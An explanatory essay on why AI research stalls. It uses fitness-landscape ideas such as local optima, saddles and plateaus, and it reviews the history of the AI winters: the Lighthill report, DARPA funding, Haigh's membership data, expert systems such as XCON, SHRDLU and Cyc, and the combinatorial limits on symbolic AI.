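# Why AI research stalls: winters, dead ends and the limits of search in many dimensions

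## What does it mean to call research a search?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build machines capable of tasks for which people need intelligence, such as translating a text or proving a theorem. Since the 1950s the field has had several periods of fast progress, separated by years in which the leading approach stopped improving or most researchers dropped it for something else. People often explain these interruptions with a picture from evolutionary biology, in which researchers wander over a landscape of possible designs in search of high ground and occasionally end up on a low hill from which every step leads down. The same picture can also be used to argue that researchers should hardly ever get stuck. Both arguments depend on a few terms with exact meanings.

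### The parts of a landscape

Every search has an objective function, the quantity that the searcher tries to raise or lower. For a model in training, this may be the number of errors on a set of examples. For a research group, it is often the score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems used to compare systems. A dimension is one thing that the searcher can vary independently of the others. A system with twenty yes-or-no design choices has twenty dimensions and 2²⁰ possible versions, a little over a million. A neural network is a model made of layers of simple connected units, and it learns the strengths of the connections, called weights, from data. Each weight is one dimension, and large networks have many billions of them.

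A search landscape consists of all possible designs, the value of each on the objective function, and a rule for which designs are one step apart. Sewall Wright, an American geneticist, introduced the idea in 1932 to describe how populations evolve, with reproductive success as the value. *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes* (Pahujani and Krug, 2025) sets out the modern version, in which the designs are genetic sequences and a step changes the letter at one site. A sequence with *L* sites and *a* possible letters at each site has (*a* − 1)*L* neighbours. A stretch of DNA a thousand letters long has 3,000 neighbours, among roughly 10⁶⁰² possible sequences of that length. The step rule matters a great deal. If a step may change two letters at once, a sequence that had no better neighbour may gain one, even though the sequences and their values are the same.

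A point with no better neighbour is a local optimum, provided that better points exist elsewhere. (Where the aim is to lower the objective, as with errors, the usual name is local minimum.)

The remaining terms need a landscape with slopes, which exists when the dimensions vary smoothly, as weights do. The gradient is the list of the objective's slopes in every dimension, and it shows the direction of steepest change. Where every slope is zero, the gradient gives no direction, but the point need not be an optimum. For example, the function x² − y² has zero slope in both dimensions where x and y are both zero, but a step either way along x leads up and a step either way along y leads down. This is called a saddle point, and it has the same shape as a mountain pass. A plateau is a region where the objective hardly changes. A searcher in the middle of one may be far from any optimum and has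 no information about which way to go.

All of this depends on measuring the right height. Pahujani and Krug recount a study of the 15 mutations that separate the spike protein of the original Wuhan coronavirus from that of the Omicron BA.1 variant. Height in that study was how strongly the protein binds to the receptor the virus uses to enter a cell. The mutations can occur in about 1.3 trillion orders, and binding did not rise at every step in any of them, so by that measure evolution had no direct upward route to Omicron. Omicron spread anyway. The researchers attributed its success to evading human immunity, which would make binding strength a poor stand-in for fitness.

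### A trap with two dimensions

Two design choices are enough to produce a local optimum. Suppose that a researcher can add component A, component B, both or neither, and that the four designs get these invented scores:

| Design | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 60 |
| A only | 55 |
| B only | 55 |
| A and B | 80 |

The researcher starts with neither A nor B, changes one thing at a time and keeps only improvements. Adding either one alone lowers the score from 60 to 55, so the researcher removes it. No other single change is possible, so the search ends at 60, twenty points below the best design, which uses both.

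The two choices interact. A alone lowers the score from 60 to 55, and so does B alone. If their effects added up, the two together would score 50, but they score 80. Adding A to a system that already has B therefore raises the score by 25 points. Parts that have to fit each other behave this way, like a plug and socket, where replacing only one makes the connection worse. The researcher's findings that A does not help and that B does not help are both correct for the system used in the tests.

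The starting point also matters. Someone who inherits a system that already contains A starts at 55, and either change improves it: removing A leads to 60, and adding B leads to 80. If they try removing A first and keep that change, they end up in the trap.

The researcher can get past this by accepting a loss of 5 points for a while or by testing A and B together. Testing pairs is quick when there are only two components, but the number of pairs grows rapidly as components are added. A system with 1,000 yes-or-no choices has 1,000 possible single changes and 499,500 possible pairs. At an hour per test on one machine, the single changes take about six weeks and the pairs take 57 years. If an improvement requires three simultaneous changes, there are 166 million combinations to try.

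### Searching over weights and searching over ideas

AI research involves two searches at once, which are easy to confuse because both can be described in terms of landscapes. In one, a training algorithm searches over a model's weights. *Non-convex Optimization for Machine Learning* (Jain and Kar, 2017) points out that most machine-learning methods train their models by solving an optimisation problem. The standard way to train a neural network is to calculate the gradient of the error, move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeat.

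Suppose one weight has a slope of 2, meaning that a small increase in the weight raises the error by twice that amount, and another has a slope of −1. With a step size of 0.01, the algorithm lowers the first weight by 0.02 and raises the second by 0.01. The error should then fall by about 2 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.05. In a real network, the algorithm adjusts all the weights together in this way. Calculating every slope takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once, however many weights there are, so the algorithm doesn't have to test each weight separately.

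Researchers, by contrast, move over ideas and designs. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, built a simple computer model of that kind of search. Their landscape covers a single research topic. Each point on it is an approach, meaning a combination of research questions, instruments and techniques, methods of analysis and background theories. The height is the significance of the truths that the approach would uncover. For people who study treatments for HIV, the dimensions might be the drug, the treatment cycle and the way of assessing the outcome. (The model itself makes do with two coordinates for the approach, though Weisberg and Muldoon grant that a realistic landscape would have many.)

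The simulated scientists cannot see this landscape. The simplest ones know only the significance of their current and previous spots. After each step, such a scientist carries on if the new spot is more significant, or goes back and sets off in a random new direction if it is less significant. If the two spots are equal, the scientist usually stays put, with a 2 per cent chance of taking a random step. This is hill climbing without a gradient, because the scientist can learn the slope only by taking a step.

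In real research, each of those steps takes money and time. To test whether a new component improves a network, a group has to build it, train the network with it, perhaps retune other settings, and measure the result. A small change can take as much money and time to test as a large one, much as an engineer who moves one strut of a bridge has to rerun the whole simulation. Automating the research would not remove this constraint. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* lists a fixed supply of computing power among the main obstacles to runaway progress in AI software, because it limits how many experiments can run in parallel. Earlier decisions also narrow the search. A comment on the essay *everyday lessons from high dimensional optimization* gives the example of a designer who, by choosing a cantilever bridge, has committed to one part of the space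 of solutions.

Unlike a gradient, a researcher who understands why A fails may guess that it needs B, and go straight from 60 to 80.

Because of these differences, results about weights do not automatically hold for ideas. Jain and Kar explain that non-convex problems (roughly, those whose landscape is not one simple bowl) are intractable in general, but that many of those in machine learning have extra structure that makes them solvable. Their finding applies to particular kinds of model and data. We cannot use theorems about slopes to determine whether the landscape of research ideas also has helpful structure, because ideas are not always connected by a continuous series of designs. For example, there is no such series between a translation program that follows hand-written rules and one that learns from examples, so nobody could calculate a slope from one to the other.

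### What people mean by a stall

People who say AI research has stalled may mean that funding and attention have declined, that measured results have stopped improving, or that researchers have abandoned a whole approach. These often happen together, but none implies the others.

An AI winter is a sharp fall in funding and interest. On the landscape, fewer people are searching and they run fewer trials, though the ground ahead may still slope upward. *Visual Conceptualizations and Models of Science* (2009) describes a model of science that separates the landscape from the searchers, using one map to show how attractive each field actually is and another to show where the researchers are. The first map changes slowly and the second much faster.

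The word "stall" best describes a period in which results stop improving on the problems that matter to a line of research, whatever happens to its funding. This can happen because researchers are at a local optimum or on a plateau, or because the next useful experiment costs more than anyone can pay. Scores can also stop rising because they are already near the test's maximum of 100 per cent.

A dead end is a line of research that makes early gains but cannot reach its goal, like a hill whose top is lower than the height sought. Researchers can mistakenly abandon an approach that could still reach its goal, or spend years on a dead end. The two cases may look alike to them because in both, the last several attempts brought no improvement. The researcher stuck at 60 in the two-choice example could easily conclude that the whole design had reached its limit.

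### The argument for steady progress

The case against long stalls is about as old as the landscape picture. Wright worried that selection would trap a species on the nearest peak, with "innumerable other peaks", higher ones, on the far side of valleys. Krug and Oros (2023), in *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes*, set this passage beside a 1931 letter in which Ronald Fisher, the British statistician and geneticist, speculated that true peaks should be very rare. As Pahujani and Krug summarise it, Fisher reasoned that a peak has to satisfy only one inequality in one dimension but many at once in many dimensions, so nearly every candidate should fail at least one and turn out to be a saddle. Wright conceded in his reply that extra dimensions make a continuously upward path more likely.

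The original mathematical argument is about smooth functions and ignores the discrete steps between gene sequences, as *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (2017) observes. Research designs also differ in discrete steps, so the argument is strongest for research when it only counts options and doesn't rely on slopes.

A research group is stuck only if every change it could make fails. Suppose each change has a probability p of improving the system, independently of the others. The probability that none of n changes works is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is only 1 per cent, a group with ten changes to try has a 90 per cent chance of being stuck. With a thousand changes, the chance falls to about 0.004 per cent, or one in 23,000. A modern AI system has thousands of things to vary, including the arrangement of the layers, the choice and order of the training data, the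 learning procedure, the numerical precision and the chips. New components add their own settings, so the number of dimensions grows as research progresses.

Adding a third component can remove the two-choice trap. Suppose that C alone scores 61, C with A scores 64, and all three together score 82. The design at 60 is no longer a local optimum. Adding C, then A, then B raises the score at every step, so the cautious researcher who was stuck before can now reach 82.

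Even if some improvement is always available, progress could still be uneven if a few huge discoveries account for most of it. Robin Hanson, an economist, holds in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that biological organisms and the industrial world progress through "lots of little things", and he expects the same of intelligence. If a field makes about N independent improvements of similar size in a typical year, its yearly total should fluctuate by a fraction of roughly 1/√N, which is 10 per cent for a hundred improvements and 1 per cent for ten thousand. The field should therefore advance fairly smoothly even if the outcome of each project is uncertain. On this view, the long stalls belong to a time when a small number of people could vary a small number of things on slow computers, and there is no reason to expect another in a field with thousands of researchers and thousands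 of dimensions.

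## When has AI research stalled, and by what measure?

Histories of AI usually count two winters, the first from about 1974 to 1980 and the second from about 1987 to 1993. These dates are based on funding. The number of researchers and the quality of their results changed at different times, and one historian of computing thinks the first winter never happened.

### The Lighthill report

The usual story starts with the Science Research Council (SRC), the main source of money for British university science. In the early 1970s it was getting more and more applications for AI research, and the group at Edinburgh University was pressing for a DEC-10, the American computer that most US researchers used. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, wanted an outsider's view of the field, so he asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician famous for his work on fluids. Lighthill finished his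 survey in July 1972, and the SRC published it with four replies from other researchers as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

Lighthill sorted the field into three categories. Category A, advanced automation, covered machines that do a useful job in place of people, such as reading print or translating. Category C was the use of computer models to study the nervous system. Category B, "Building Robots", fell between them and covered machines and programs that mimic a human skill without doing useful work, for example by stacking coloured blocks on a table. He found respectable progress in categories A and C, though much less than researchers had hoped for when they entered the field. The robot work discouraged him so much that he doubted whether AI was a single field. He singled out one general cause of the disappointment, the combinatorial explosion, in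 which the possibilities facing a program multiply as its problem grows. He also noticed that the promises had not become more modest, since scientists were still writing to him in 1972 that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

The survey was less independent than it looked. In *What is science for?* (2020), the historian of science Jon Agar used Lighthill's private papers to show that the SRC had steered him beforehand. The council also seems to have worried about costs, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI laboratory, complained in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that Lighthill referred to many authors but to no specific papers. He also wrote that if Lighthill's three categories were taken seriously, most AI researchers would "lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately".

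Lighthill's categories probably came from Donald Michie, the AI researcher who led the Edinburgh work that Lighthill criticised. Michie had drawn a map of the field for the SRC in 1964. It was shaped like a dumbbell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other, and a connecting bar marked with a question mark. Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken his own map from it, directly or indirectly.

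Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, wrote in his reply to Lighthill's account of the results that he basically agreed with the conclusions, and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked on AI at Edinburgh, disputed only one point. If they were right, the stall in results came before the winter, because the disappointments Lighthill listed had built up in the 1950s and 1960s, when money was easier to get. After 1973, British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

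### Congress and the Pentagon

Much more of the money was American. Thomas Haigh, a historian at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, describes where it went in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a December 2023 column in Communications of the ACM. In the 1960s, the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) reportedly supplied over half of the money spent on AI worldwide, mostly to MIT and Stanford. ARPA funded people it knew, without holding formal competitions or asking for specific products.

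That arrangement ended for reasons that had little to do with AI. During the Vietnam War many people worried that the military had too much influence over universities, and in 1973 Congress barred the agency from funding work without a direct military use. The agency, now called DARPA (the D stands for Defense), began to attach more conditions to its grants. Machine translation, a branch of AI, had already lost its US funding after a critical report in 1966.

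The conventional account is that Lighthill's criticisms reached the United States and led funders there to ask harder questions. Haigh says it is unclear how an attack on one controversial British laboratory could have set off an international collapse, or whether it did. The new law is enough to explain why DARPA became stricter, and it applied to every subject the agency funded. A funder's retreat from AI is therefore poor evidence that the research had stopped producing results.

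### Did the field shrink?

Haigh looked at membership figures for SIGART, the special interest group on AI within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society of computer scientists. SIGART circulated news and research abstracts. It had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. Membership rose to 3,500 by the middle of 1978, although the five years after 1973 are supposed to have been the darkest of the first AI winter.

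SIGART's membership grew by about 19 per cent a year before the Lighthill report and 23 per cent a year after it. The ACM's total membership grew by less than 50 per cent between 1969 and 1978. By 1978, one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART, up from at most about one in forty in 1969.

Haigh's other source is Google's Ngram Viewer, which shows how often a phrase occurs in a large collection of books. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common through the 1970s. Its growth had paused for a few years in the mid-1960s, a period most histories describe as a golden age. The field also grew by other measures in the 1970s. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the international AI conference in 1977, and American researchers founded a national association two years later.

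Some of AI's leading figures remember a freeze even though the field was growing. In Singularity Weblog's *AI is So Hot, We've Forgotten All About the AI Winter*, Nils Nilsson recalls that work went well at first "but it stalled", and the article dates the lean years to the late 1970s and early 1980s. Nilsson worked at SRI, a research institute that had separated from Stanford University, and SRI's robot project lost its ARPA money. Haigh points out that only a few institutions ever had the big informal contracts, so only they could lose them. Their researchers and graduates were also more likely to give keynote lectures and write memoirs than, say, a lecturer at a smaller university who joined SIGART in 1975. Six of the nine invited papers at the 1977 conference came from McCarthy, from Marvin Minsky of MIT, or from Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon and the line of students he had trained.

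### What the counts leave out

I would not call a SIGART member a researcher without further evidence.

 

SIGART's bulletin described American AI research as a few highly visible sites, many smaller ones, and scattered people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. In Haigh's figures, someone in another field who only read the newsletter counts the same as a full-time researcher at MIT. The figures are good evidence that interest in AI did not collapse, but they don't show how many people were paid to work on it or how many experiments they could run. AI research then depended on large, expensive computers, so the number of people working on AI could rise while the number of serious experiments fell.

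Whether AI seems to have stalled also depends on what its growth is compared with. In his next column, *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, February 2024), Haigh mentions that American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later. The number grew by about 20 per cent a year, nearly as fast as SIGART, so AI was roughly keeping pace with the supply of new computer scientists.

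Word counts are flawed too, because they count books that attack AI as well as books that praise it, and several critics published attacks in this period. Neither of Haigh's sources measures results. He writes in the later column that most of the AI systems in the textbooks of the time never went beyond carefully chosen demonstration problems.

The computer scientist James Hendler made the closest thing to a reply to Haigh's column in 2008, before the column appeared. He argued that the American cuts of the 1970s were real but took five to ten years to have their effect, because projects already approved ran their course (summarised in Wilson 2025, *NLP Meets the World*). A delay would explain how SIGART could keep growing through 1978, and it fits Nilsson's memory of lean years around 1980. It fits the second winter, the one Hendler wanted to explain, less well, because five to ten years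 after 1974 is 1979 to 1984, when new money was pouring in. Hendler also named two other causes, the spread of cheap hardware and researchers' habit of disowning expert systems once industry had made them work.

Other authors still place a winter in the 1970s but disagree about its cause. *Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) traces it to Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 criticism of neural networks.

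### A boom and a forecast

Nobody seriously disputes that the second winter happened. The boom before it rested on expert systems, programs that apply the rules a human specialist would use, for example to diagnose a blood infection. The computer manufacturer DEC used one called XCON to turn customers' requirements into configurations that its factories could build. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Peter Hart, who had moved from working on robots at SRI to expert systems and then co-founded a company, recalled that a new company seemed to appear every week.

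Governments joined in because of Japan's Fifth Generation project. It began in the early 1980s with a budget of about $850 million and was meant to produce computers that people could talk to in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor behind several of the first expert systems and a co-founder of three AI companies, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. He called for a national programme modelled on the space shuttle. Britain responded with the Alvey programme, and Europe with ESPRIT.

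DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion. The agency promised Congress direct military applications and chose self-driving vehicles as a test case. According to Haigh, DARPA assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would work on a large scale once the hardware improved.

In 1984 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel on "The Dark Ages of AI". Drew McDermott, a Yale professor, asked the audience to imagine the worst case five years ahead. In this scenario, Strategic Computing has collapsed because its vehicles can't drive themselves, the Fifth Generation and the startups have failed, and the big companies have lost interest. Nobody can get money for AI, so everybody renames their projects. McDermott thought this was unlikely, but said some people already called it the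 "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, quoted by Haigh, write that the agency's leaders "elected simply to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet" and turned to high-performance numerical computing. Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without reaching its original goals. Companies that had bought expert systems found that they had to hire new experts to maintain them, and the market shrank. *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, part of a British exchange about the Lighthill affair, cites a July 1990 Wall Street Journal headline about the AI industry, "Slow Growth, Big Cutbacks".

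Relational databases went from idea to prototype to university-linked startups in roughly the same years as expert systems, and one of the resulting companies, Oracle, became one of the most successful in the world. The trouble with expert systems was therefore not a general loss of interest in software from research laboratories. The record of public funding is harder to interpret, because the Reagan administration's budget cuts also reduced Strategic Computing, and some of that program's research went well. Its speech recognition projects made good progress, and its vehicle work at Carnegie Mellon became a foundation for later self-driving cars.

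Ted Senator argues in *Implications for AI Research* that commercial potential drives AI's booms, but that the busts also reduce research funding. The late 1980s fit this pattern, but the 1970s do not, because AI had hardly any commercial market then.

### How long did the slump last?

The conventional end date is 1993, but Haigh describes a slump of two decades. In Google's book data, mentions of artificial intelligence fell steeply in the 1990s, and by 2010 they were below a third of their peak and still falling. The Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, went to AI researchers in 1994 and then to none between 1995 and 2010. (It had also passed AI over between 1975 and 1994, though prizes come years after the work they reward.)

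Pitkäranta and Hyvönen collected 16 published charts of AI's ups and downs and rescaled each so that its highest point was +10 and its lowest −10. Together the charts show a winter from 1995 to 2010, which begins after the conventionally dated winter has ended. Because the rescaling gives every chart the same low, however mild its author thought the downturn was, the combined charts are better evidence of when downturns happened than of how deep they were.

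The objection to word counts is stronger here than for the 1970s. If researchers rename their projects, as McDermott predicted, mentions of "artificial intelligence" fall even when the work continues. Haigh himself notes that research on neural networks continued under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen make a similar case for the Semantic Web, an attempt to describe web pages in a form that programs can reason about. They argue that research on it boomed between 2000 and 2010, yet the ACM classifies the subject under information systems.

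Some other measures were rising. The ACM's 1991 model curriculum made AI and robotics one of ten subjects for every computer science student, and in South Korea both AI funding and AI publications grew steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Haigh accepts that AI probably survived better as a subject of teaching and research than the decline in word use suggests.

The methods developed in these years are stronger evidence of the same point. Researchers developed Q-learning (a way to learn from trial and error) and convolutional networks for reading handwritten digits in 1989, long short-term memory networks for sequences in 1997, random forests in 2001, and, in 2003, a neural language model that learned to represent words as lists of numbers. All of these are still in use or led directly to methods that are. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, Haigh's final column in Communications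 of the ACM (February 2025), also dates the field's turn towards probability and large data sets to the winter. Symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules, had stalled on its goal of general intelligence, while the statistical methods were improving with much less attention.

| Period | Money | People | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s to 1973 | Generous in the US, mainly at MIT and Stanford; machine translation loses support after 1966 | SIGART doubles between 1969 and 1973 | Good demonstrations on small problems; widespread disappointment by 1972 |
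| 1974–1980 | Falls in Britain; comes with more conditions in the US, where elite laboratories suffer most | SIGART nearly triples by 1978 | Systems with specialist knowledge work in narrow areas; general methods make little headway |
| 1980–1987 | Companies and governments spend heavily | SIGART keeps growing; employers compete for anyone with AI experience | Expert systems save some companies money; broader goals remain out of reach |
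| 1987–1993 | Falls in the US, rises in South Korea | No comparable count; AI becomes a core undergraduate subject | Speech recognition improves; the Fifth Generation and the military vehicle miss their goals |
| 1993 to about 2010 | Reportedly low for work under the name of AI | No comparable count; many researchers use other names | Symbolic AI remains stalled on general intelligence; statistical and neural methods improve |

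## Why did symbolic AI stop scaling?

By the early 1970s, symbolic programs could prove simple theorems, solve puzzles and hold short conversations about toy blocks. Most relied on search. The program listed the steps it could take, then the steps that could follow each of those, and carried on until some sequence reached the goal. This scaled badly because the number of sequences grew exponentially with the length of the task, and the human knowledge that programmers added to shorten the search took a lot of work to write and maintain.

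### Combinatorial explosion

Suppose a program has 10 choices at every step. There are then 100 possible sequences of two steps, and 10ᵈ sequences of d steps. A six-step task has a million sequences, which a computer that checks a billion a second can search in a millisecond. A 20-step task has 10²⁰, which would take the same computer about 3,000 years. The second task is only a little over three times as long, so a program can succeed in a six-step demonstration with almost no sign that 20 steps would be impractical.

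Faster hardware doesn't help much, because a computer a thousand times faster can manage only three more steps in the same time. In a 1973 report with colleagues, Lighthill noted that combinatorial explosion had quickly cancelled any gain in computing power in theorem proving.

*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) uses chess as an example. With about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game (counting each player's moves separately), there are 35⁸⁰, or about 10¹²³, possible games. Alpha-beta pruning drops a line of play as soon as one reply shows it is worse than an option the program has already found. In the best case this halves the exponent, which still leaves more than 10⁶¹ games to search.

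Knowing which choices to ignore does help. If a rule of thumb cuts the 10 choices to 2, the 20-step task has 2²⁰ sequences, about a million, and the search takes a millisecond again. Lighthill found that the problem-solving programs of his time worked only when programmers had built in a lot of human knowledge about the particular problem. But rules of thumb make mistakes. Suppose only one sequence works, and the rule keeps the right choice 95 per cent of the time at each step. The right sequence then has a 74 per cent chance of surviving six steps, but only a 36 per cent chance of surviving 20.

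### What NP-completeness rules out

Perhaps a cleverer method could avoid the explosion altogether. In the early 1970s, theorists found strong reasons to doubt it.

The satisfiability problem starts with a list of statements, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false". The task is to determine whether any combination of true and false meets all the conditions. There are 2ⁿ combinations for n statements, so finding one that works may take a long time, even though each is quick to check.

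NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, where "quickly" means in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n³. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can quickly rewrite every other problem in NP as a case of it, so a fast method for any NP-complete problem would solve every problem in NP quickly. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that satisfiability is NP-complete, and the next year Richard Karp published a list of 21 NP-complete problems. Nobody has found a fast method for any of them, and most computer scientists think none exists, though nobody has proved it. For 60 statements, n³ is only 216,000, but there are 2⁶⁰ combinations of true and false, which would take 37 years to check at a billion a second.

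Researchers then looked at planning, reasoning, game playing and learning, and kept finding that the key problems were NP-complete "or worse", according to the AI researcher Michael Wooldridge, quoted in Thomas Haigh's Communications of the ACM column on the 1970s. Planning can be worse because the plan itself may be enormous. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, moving a stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so a program that produces a billion moves a second would need 585 years to write out the plan for 64 discs. For reasoning, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no program can always decide whether a statement follows from a set of axioms if the statements can use "every" and "some" freely.

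These results concern the worst case. If a problem is NP-complete and P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no method is fast on every instance, but a method may still be fast on the instances people care about. Satisfiability, for example, is easy when each condition mentions only two statements. It is NP-complete with three per condition, but the hard cases among randomly generated problems mostly fall in a narrow band around 4.3 conditions per statement. With far fewer conditions, solutions are plentiful, and with far more, contradictions turn up early. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar give the same caveat about a theorem on the hardness of training neural networks.

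NP-completeness is therefore a good reason to give up on finding one fast method for everything. But we can't use it to predict whether a particular program will fail at a particular job, and the three best-known symbolic systems had rather different problems.

### SHRDLU

Terry Winograd described SHRDLU in his 1971 thesis at MIT. A person typed English sentences, and the program moved blocks with a simulated robot arm and typed its replies. *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) includes a long sample dialogue. When the person tells the program to grasp "the pyramid", it replies that it doesn't know which one, because there are three in the scene. It can explain why it moved a block earlier. After the person defines a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, it builds one.

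The person told the program to put the blue pyramid on the block in the box. This could mean putting the pyramid onto a block that was already in the box, or putting a pyramid that was already on a block into the box. The program checked its record of the scene, found that the second reading made no sense there, and carried out the first.

Winograd had chosen the blocks because people draw on everything they know to interpret a sentence, and he thought it would be folly to try to give a program all of that. So he picked "a tiny bit of the world" and described it thoroughly. The program had a record of every object, its colour and what it rested on. Ten words with three senses each can be read in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways, but on a table of toy blocks most words had one sense, and the program could test the few remaining readings against a complete list of facts.

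Outside the blocks world there is no such list. Winograd gave the example "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke", where the meaning of "it" depends on what the speaker has just asked for. If it was the toolbox, the table broke, because tools can't mend a bottle. If it was furniture polish, the bottle broke, because people don't polish a broken table. Winograd admitted that SHRDLU had hardly any of the knowledge needed to work this out.

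Winograd later judged SHRDLU more harshly. According to Haigh's column on the AI boom in Communications of the ACM, he said that the famous dialogue followed a careful script and that the program was never robust enough to work reliably, even with blocks. If so, scaling up was only part of the problem, because SHRDLU's small-scale success was also less solid than the textbooks suggested.

### XCON

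XCON, DEC's expert system for configuring its VAX computers, worked in real use, not only in demonstrations. According to the teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, DEC had tried and failed to write a conventional program for the job. It then brought in John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon (not Drew McDermott, who warned of an AI winter in 1984).

A typical VAX had about 90 components. If each could go in just two places, there would be 2⁹⁰ arrangements, or about 10²⁷. *R1* (McDermott, 1981) explains that XCON needed little search because it had enough knowledge about configuration to recognise what to do at each step. Its knowledge took the form of rules, each with a condition and an action to take when the condition held.

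By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy, which means between 1,600 and 4,000 were faulty. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* puts the savings at $25 million a year. DEC claimed more than $40 million, but that figure also covers a related system. It isn't clear whether either figure subtracts the cost of upkeep.

Maintaining the rules took considerable work. According to Haigh, the first release had 480 configuration rules. Another count, of about 750 rules in the version delivered in 1980, probably includes rules that did other jobs. By 1987 there were about 6,200, and roughly half of them changed every year as DEC brought out new products. In 1989, 59 technical staff maintained DEC's expert systems.

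Rules became harder to add because they interact. Suppose one rule puts the disk controller in the first free slot. DEC then releases a network card that works only in slot one, so an engineer adds a rule for it. Both rules are sensible, but if the controller's rule runs first, the controller takes the only slot the card can use. The engineer adds an exception that moves the controller to slot two. A third rule, about cable lengths, was written for a controller in slot one, so it now selects a cable that is too short. The exception doesn't mention cables, so the engineer discovers the problem only through testing or a customer complaint.

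With n rules, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might clash. That is 114,960 pairs for 480 rules and 19.2 million for 6,200, so the rules grew 13-fold and the pairs 167-fold. If one pair in a hundred interacts, an engineer adding a rule has about five interactions to consider in the first version and 62 in the 1987 version. Changing half of the larger set in a year would then mean checking roughly 190,000 interactions. The real number was surely lower, because McDermott had divided the job into stages and rules from different stages seldom competed. But dividing up the rules only helps where the stages are independent, and a new product can affect several at once.

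Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar suggest that expert systems faced their own combinatorial explosion, since matching rules against p facts could involve 2ᵖ combinations in the worst case. They call this an illustration, and it poorly explains XCON's difficulties. XCON kept configuring computers, but maintaining it took more and more work.

### Cyc

Expert systems failed abruptly outside their specialities because they had no common sense. Doug Lenat thought the remedy was far more knowledge, and he began the Cyc project in the early 1980s to supply it. The plan was for people to write down an encyclopedia's worth of everyday knowledge in a formal language, which Lenat estimated would take about 2,000 person-years. The system would then have enough knowledge to learn the rest from books and newspapers.

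Common sense involves a surprising number of facts. Painting a block doesn't move it, but a logical system can't conclude that the block is still on the table unless something in its knowledge implies it. This is known as the frame problem. In the most obvious way of writing such knowledge down, as Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar point out, the number of statements about what stays the same grows with the number of actions times the number of facts. A hundred actions and a thousand facts could need up to 100,000 of them. (Later logics have more compact ways to do it.)

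The statements in a knowledge base also have to agree with each other. In standard logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a system that contains "birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins don't fly" can prove anything. Cyc's developers addressed this by dividing the knowledge into contexts that only had to be internally consistent. But then the system has to work out which contexts apply to a question, which is often the hard part of answering it.

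Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC, an American industrial consortium set up to compete with Japan. These figures seem too high for one project and may describe the whole consortium. Four hundred people working from 1983 to 1994, when Cyc left MCC, would have put in 4,400 person-years, more than twice what Lenat said the whole encyclopedia needed.

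Cyc passed to a private company, which still develops and licenses it. It has grown to about 30 million rules but never became able to learn the rest by reading. Haigh attributes this failure partly to the impossibility of building a single consistent body of knowledge.

### Where symbolic methods kept improving

Meanwhile, researchers working on narrower problems made a great deal of progress, including on some that had looked hopeless in the 1970s.

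Satisfiability is the clearest case. A modern solver guesses whether some of the statements are true or false, works out what follows, and backs up if it reaches a contradiction. Since the mid-1990s, solvers have also traced which guesses caused the contradiction. Suppose a solver has made 50 guesses and the contradiction comes only from the third and the seventeenth. It adds a condition that forbids that pair of values, which rules out a quarter of all possible combinations. Solvers of this kind now handle industrial problems with millions of statements, such as checking chip designs for errors.

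In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a satisfiability solver to settle an open question in mathematics. They showed that the whole numbers from 1 to n can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² share a colour, but only if n is at most 7,824. There are about 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour 7,825 numbers, and 800 processors ruled them all out in about two days. Satisfiability is NP-complete, though, and a solver that can handle a million statements describing a circuit can fail on a random problem with fewer than a thousand, because the random problem lacks the structure that the solver exploits in industrial problems.

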